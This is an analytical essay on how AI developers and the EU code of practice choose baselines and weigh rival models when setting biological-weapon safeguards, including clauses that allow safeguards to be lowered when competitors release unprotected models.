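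Anthropic compares new models with its other models to decide which safeguards to apply. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance beyond the company's most capable one. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5, another of its models, and gave Opus 5 the same protections as Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October. Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 5 or higher on four tests, and below Opus 5. Anthropic had treated both of those models as able to help with known weapons, so it treated Haiku 5.5 the same way.

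This reasoning is an efficient and mostly sound basis for keeping safeguards in place. If an earlier model needed filters, a new one that is at least as capable needs them too, so there is no need for another trial. But the conclusion is only as reliable as the first judgement. Anthropic first applied these protections to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, and the uncertainty in that decision carries over to every later model that inherits the classification. In September 2026, Anthropic still found it difficult to say "with full confidence whether any model passes" its threshold for significant uplift with known weapons.

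The same reasoning is riskier when used to reassure. A company that calls its new model "no more dangerous than our last model" is using a present-day baseline that includes only its own products, and a long series of such findings could hide a large total increase in danger.

### Stronger safeguards without proof of uplift

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had the results of its planning trial, which is more evidence than most developers have had since. Anthropic also reported that within a year its models had gone from scoring below experts on the virology test to scoring comfortably above them. These results didn't prove that a novice could build a weapon, but Anthropic switched on stronger protections because, it said, "clearly ruling out" the risk was no longer possible. Epoch AI had doubts about the tests but thought the decision was largely justified.

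OpenAI followed two months later. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI executives had told Axios in June 2025 that upcoming models would probably reach the High level. On 17 July the company released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code. The company treated it as High although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

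The agent's test results alone would hardly have required this decision. The agent did no better than earlier models on virology. On ProtocolQA it beat them all but scored below the median expert, and on the tacit-knowledge set it fell short of the experts' combined score of 80%. OpenAI argued instead that its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of the High level, and that a series of seemingly minor improvements could together bring a model to that level.

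This addresses risk creep, in which no single release adds enough risk to trigger safeguards. But small increases can add up to a threshold only if they are measured from a fixed baseline. OpenAI's framework uses the tools of 2021 as that baseline, but the company had not measured how far novices could get with either those tools or the agent. It knew that the agent helped novices more than the 2021 tools did, but it guessed how much more.

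The decision was still reasonable. A developer that waits for definitive evidence before adding a filter has to release the model without one or delay the release for months. If the developer adds a filter that proves unnecessary, it can remove it later.

Developers then extended this precaution to models well behind the frontier, including Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, a small model built for speed, and GPT-5.5 Instant, the first model in its Instant line that OpenAI treated as High in biology. Meanwhile, developers have turned their attention to the next threshold up. For Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic listed "rule-out evaluations" for the level above the one it had already assumed.

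### The baselines in current system cards

OpenAI and Anthropic treat every model in the table below as able to help novices with known weapons, but none as having reached the threshold for novel weapons. The entries for Anthropic's models follow its own summaries.

| Model | Compared with, for known weapons | Compared with, for novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Experts' scores, earlier OpenAI models, specialists' opinions | Specialists' view of what existing resources offer |
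| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Earlier Claude models | Mythos 5 and Opus 5; expert judgement |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Experts' scores | Marks that OpenAI set with expert advice; existing software in some tests |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Earlier Claude models | Mythos 5.1; expert judgement |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September 2026) | Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 |
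| Claude Haiku 5.5 (October 2026) | Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and newer Claude models |

The middle column doesn't include a novice without the model, the tools of 2021 or the online resources of 2023 as a baseline. OpenAI's restatement of its High threshold in the Astra card describes meaningful assistance to novices but omits the clause about 2021. Anthropic implies that it still runs tests with human participants on its most capable models, but it explains its classification of Opus 5.5 by saying that the model is broadly as capable as earlier ones it had "conservatively treated" as crossing the threshold. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says, with some uncertainty, that the model gives limited uplift to people "who otherwise lack the ability". The word "otherwise" implies a baseline, but the phrase doesn't specify what those people could use instead of the model.

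OpenAI's most explicit comparison with existing tools concerns the Critical level, even though that level's definition names no baseline. In one test of DNA design, OpenAI compared Astra's sequences with those from Ledidi, a free design program. The threshold was a 90% win rate, and Astra won about 11% of the time. Another test measured how well Astra could predict which variants of a virus shell would work, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. A simple method based on a freely available protein model scored 0.29. Astra, which had data from such a model, scored 0.53, below OpenAI's threshold of 0.60.

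A comparison is easy to run when the alternative is software, because an evaluator can test it on the same problem in an afternoon. A novice's alternative to Astra is several months of work with a web browser, so the High level is judged by expert scores instead of a comparison. OpenAI is retiring the Ledidi test, partly because another computer model judged the designs and nobody had confirmed in a laboratory that a better score meant better binding.

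### What the baseline still decides

Once a developer says only that it can't rule out uplift, the baseline no longer affects whether a leading model gets safeguards. Changing OpenAI's reference year from 2021 to 2023 would not have changed any of the numbers in Astra's results for the High level.

A baseline still matters for less capable models, because "cannot rule out" covers a great deal without one. Nobody has proved that an ordinary search engine gives novices no significant help towards a weapon. Developers don't treat search engines as dangerous because they are part of the baseline, so the comparison already includes the help they give. Small AI models will need a similar limit. Haiku 5.5 received safeguards because it scores like models that already had them, and the same reasoning will apply to smaller and smaller models until someone specifies how much help is too little to matter.

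Anthropic also decided how strong its safeguards should be by comparing models. It gave Opus 5.5 broader restrictions, which also limit some biology research that could do good as well as harm. It gave Sonnet 5.5 only the narrower filters because it judged the model well behind Opus 5.5 on novel weapons. Both models were below the formal threshold, so the broader restrictions are a second layer of precaution. An article on gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement bias developers towards finding that a model has not crossed a threshold, and that intermediate warning levels would correct this. Anthropic's two sets of safeguards already work a little like those levels, except that Anthropic uses its own models as reference points.

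Finally, a developer needs a baseline if it wants to remove a precaution. OpenAI says that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change" its decision to treat Astra as High. Such a study would need a control group. If novices with Astra did no better than novices with today's chatbots, Astra could still meet the threshold, because both groups might do far better than novices could in 2021. If novices with Astra did no better than novices with today's web and no chatbots, and the trial was large enough to exclude a meaningful gain, OpenAI would have a good argument for lowering the classification. It has not said which comparison it would accept, or how small the difference would have to be.

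## Deciding on release when other models are already available

After a developer decides that its model has crossed a capability threshold, it still has to decide which safeguards would make the model acceptable to release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two thresholds applied in sequence, one for what the model could do without safeguards and one for the risk that remains with them. A developer can use a different baseline for each. For the first, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021, but it takes rival models into account when it judges whether its safeguards are good enough.

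The stage at which a developer counts rival models affects what it has to justify. Microsoft includes open-weight models in its first comparison, so a model that adds little to them might never cross the threshold, and Microsoft would have nothing to explain. A developer that counts rivals only at the second step has already said that its model may be dangerous, and has to argue that weaker safeguards are enough.

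### OpenAI's three conditions

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI tells the group to consider the model's capability, the threat, the effectiveness of the safeguards and "the baseline risk from other deployments". To assess that baseline risk, the group reviews other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, along with any public evidence of their safeguards.

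Section 4.3 of the framework goes further. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another company develops or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

1. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
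3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI included the third condition to avoid a race to the bottom. It constrains OpenAI somewhat if the rival uses moderately good filters. But if the rival has released an open-weight model with no working safeguards, almost any filter would be more protective, so the first condition is nearly the only constraint. OpenAI doesn't say how large an increase in risk would be "meaningful", or whether it would restore its own safeguards if the rival later added some.

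The three conditions apply only to section 4.3. The advisory group could therefore give some weight to a rival's model in an ordinary review and find the existing safeguards sufficient, without OpenAI announcing any change. But OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, which should show whether the decision depended on rivals' models.

### From a footnote to a procedure at Anthropic

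Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy addressed the same situation in a footnote. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that it would add little to the risk itself. If it lowered them, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The Frontier Model Forum also reports a commitment to remain more conservative than the other developer, but the footnote does not include that commitment.

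The current policy, version 3.4, turns this into a procedure. Anthropic defines *marginal risk analysis* as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" matters, because a rival's closed model with a fixable fault would be a doubtful example. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies even partly on this kind of argument, it must disclose:

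- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or building more capable ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

These disclosures go into a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance, must also approve the report. Anthropic also promises to say when it considers a model's absolute risk significant, even if the model adds little risk beyond that of rivals' models.

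Anthropic allows such arguments on the grounds that a careful developer that pauses alone may let the least careful ones set the pace, and may lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument against halting development, but a much weaker one for removing a biology filter, since a company can keep training and selling models with the filter in place. Filters use computing power and leave some legitimate questions unanswered, but they burden a company far less than a pause would. Anthropic seems to accept this distinction, since it plans to keep its protections against known chemical and biological weapons whatever other companies do.

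### Google and Meta

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures the harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. When Google then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google says the marginal risk from releasing its own "is likely low".

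Google may also lower the security level it recommends for its model weights if the model is not meaningfully different from public models with weaker security. The Frontier Model Forum quoted an earlier version of this provision, which referred to models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The newer wording refers to the rival models' security and no longer mentions whether they have caused harm. The provision does not require Google to announce that it has relied on a rival's model or to stay safer than that rival.

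Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is stricter about the remaining risk. A model that could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario needs safeguards that reduce its risk to "moderate or lower" before release. In one biological refusal test, for example, Meta's criteria include safe responses to at least 80% of requests, and to at least 40% under a typical set of attempts to bypass the safeguards.

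Meta still compares its models with others. It picks a *reference class* of similar models, including other companies', tests them and publishes the results alongside its own. When it assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, it considers evaluations of other relevant models and incidents involving them. Another company's model could also affect whether Meta's reaches the Critical level, since one way to reach that level is to "uniquely enable" a scenario. If an open-weight model already enabled the scenario, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it. But Meta's model would still need safeguards if it reached the High level.

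### The EU's comparison with safe models

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety commitments that companies can sign to show compliance with the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission says these commitments are relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Like OpenAI's section 4.3, they involve comparing new models with existing ones, but in almost the opposite way.

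Companies that sign the code normally have to let independent outsiders evaluate their models. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, explains that a company can skip this if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code. (It can also skip this if it can't find a qualified evaluator.) The company has to show that the two models have comparable benchmark results and are similar in other respects, such as architecture. *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a related exemption from publishing summaries of safety documents.

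A company cannot get an exemption by pointing to a rival's dangerous model, because the reference model must already have met the code's requirements. The exemptions save the company work without lowering the safety standard. Risk can still rise gradually if each new model becomes the reference for the next, so a company should also compare each one with the original reference.

### One decision under each rule

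The example of the invented company from the discussion of baselines illustrates what each rule permits. With its new model, without safeguards, 22% of novices complete a proxy task, compared with 5% using the tools of 2021 and 8% using today's resources without generative AI. The new model's success rate is 4.4 times the 2021 rate, well over a twofold threshold. But if the 20% who succeed with existing chatbots could all do so with a single open-weight model, the new model adds little to what anyone can already download, because its success rate is only 1.1 times as high.

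| Rule | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, section 4.3 | Lower its safeguards, if it can confirm the rival's capability and lack of protection and meets the three conditions |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Lower its safeguards if the rival poses a serious risk to the world, while acknowledging the overall risk and pressing for US regulation |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Argue that its marginal risk is low, with the required disclosures and approvals, though its stated plan is to keep its current protections |
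| Google | Count the open-weight model as a reason to accept weaker safeguards or security |
| Meta | Consider evidence about the open-weight model, but release only with safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" |
| EU code | Claim an exemption only if the open-weight model itself complies with the code and the new model is similarly safe |

Even if the company knows all four success rates, it can't tell how much its release would add without knowing what attackers would otherwise use. Suppose 100 malicious novices try the task. If all of them would have used the open-weight model, 20 succeed without the new model and 22 with it, so perfect safeguards would prevent two successes. But to use the open-weight model, they have to find it, get suitable hardware and set it up. If only half would have managed that and the rest would have worked without AI, 14 would have succeeded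 (10 with the open-weight model and 4 without). If all 100 would use the new model because it is a convenient app, 22 would succeed, so releasing it without safeguards would add eight successes instead of two.

Under OpenAI's first condition, the company might reasonably call two extra successes in a hundred too few to matter, but eight would be harder to dismiss. The evidence for lowering safeguards therefore has to cover attackers' habits as well as the two models.

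### Proving that a rival is equally capable and unprotected

An open-weight rival is the easier kind to test because the company can download it, give it the same software tools as its own model, and run both through the same tests. The company should also try to remove the rival's refusals and train it further on relevant material, as Meta does with its own models before it considers publishing their weights. Otherwise, a rival that refuses to answer may look less capable than it is. The company should record how much skill and money this takes, because a safeguard that costs $100 to remove offers much less protection than one that costs $1 million.

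Equal test scores don't prove equal uplift, and a human trial large enough to do so would be expensive. Suppose the true success rate for novices is 20% with either model, and the company wants to rule out that its own model raises the rate by 5 percentage points or more compared with the other. To have an 80% chance of ruling that out, it would need about 1,000 people in each group, whereas Reflection AI used ten per group to compare Beam with Kimi K3.

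The company can use a rival's closed model only as it is sold, filters included. It can test whether those filters are easy to evade, but it can't see the underlying model or how the rival monitors suspicious accounts. A rival that hasn't published its safeguards may still have them, since companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to establish what competitors are doing. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* likewise notes that companies usually have the necessary information only about their own models.

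OpenAI would also need stronger evidence to lower its safeguards than it needed to adopt them, which is awkward but sensible for a precaution. It treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. To use section 4.3, it would have to confirm rigorously that a rival's model is High. A side-by-side test could show that the rival's model is about as capable as OpenAI's own, but it can't prove that the rival's model is dangerous if OpenAI hasn't proved that its own is.

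The evidence is weaker still when the rival has not released its model. OpenAI's clause covers systems that others have developed, even if they haven't released them, and Anthropic's old footnote covered developers who were about to pass a threshold. Attackers can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it, so its existence is a poor reason to relax the safeguards on a released one.

### What an open-weight release changes for good

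A company that lowered its safeguards because a closed rival lacked good filters loses that justification if the rival adds them. The company should then restore its safeguards, which it can do if its own model is also closed. An open-weight rival stays in the present-day baseline for every later release, because nobody can recall the copies. It may also raise that baseline over time, as people train it further or build better software around it.

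An available open-weight model limits what other companies' safeguards can achieve. In the invented case, perfect safeguards on every closed model would still leave 20% of novices able to complete the task if they could get and run the open-weight model. OpenAI acknowledges that a rival's unprotected system could limit how much its own safeguards reduce risk. Those safeguards would still deny attackers the more convenient product and any extra ability it offered.

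A developer that plans to publish its own weights should not use a closed model's availability to justify the release. The closed model's owner might fix its filters in a week, while the new weights would stay in circulation. Another open-weight model is a fairer comparison because its weights can't be recalled either. OpenAI requires a new assessment when it releases the weights of an existing model, and Meta updates its published report when a model moves from closed to open release. Google, however, may accept a lower level of security if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

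### Whether anyone has used these clauses

There is no well-known case of a developer lowering its biological safeguards under one of these clauses. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI would have to announce any use of section 4.3, and it has continued to treat new models such as Astra as High.

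Google is harder to judge from outside because it lists other companies' models as one of several factors in its assessment of the remaining risk, so it could rely on them without formally changing its safeguards. The lack of a public announcement is therefore only weak evidence about Google, though it is good evidence about OpenAI.

### Moving the baseline date

A fixed baseline year becomes less useful as it ages, because more of the change since then comes from things other than AI. Google reviews its framework at least once a year, and other developers could use similar reviews to reconsider their baseline years. But a developer that changes the year can get the same effect as a marginal-risk clause without meeting any of the clause's conditions. If the hypothetical company replaced 2021 with the present and included the open-weight model in the baseline, its model's ratio would fall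 from 4.4 to 1.1, below the twofold threshold, although neither the model nor the danger had changed. The company could then remove its safeguards without announcing that it had relaxed its standards.

Progress outside AI is a better reason to revise the baseline's date. The company could update the papers, kits and services in the baseline but still exclude generative AI. This would raise the baseline rate from 5% to 8% and give a ratio of 2.75. Trials can approximate this baseline, unlike the one for 2021, and the safeguards on new models wouldn't depend on how many dangerous models rivals have released.

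When a developer moves its baseline to a later date, it could report at least one model's uplift against both the old and new baselines. Readers could then see how much of the apparent fall in uplift came from the new date. Statisticians often do something similar when they change the base year of a price index, publishing the old and new series side by side for a while.

A developer that wants a later baseline date should have to justify it, because a later date usually makes its model look safer. The existing procedures are fairly weak. At Anthropic, a decision that relies heavily on marginal risk needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but for changes to the policy, the board only consults the Trust and gives the approval itself. The change-log entry for the February 2026 rewrite doesn't mention that the 2023 baseline for known weapons was dropped, and refers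 readers to a separate summary. It would be more consistent to treat any revision that adds newer AI models to the baseline as a marginal-risk argument, with the same disclosures and approvals, and to have someone outside the company check the figures.

A developer that keeps an old baseline date doesn't have to explain its choice as fully, since the likely error is to put safeguards on a model that didn't need them. Biologists whose questions the filters block could still reasonably ask how much of the measured uplift since 2021 is due to AI.
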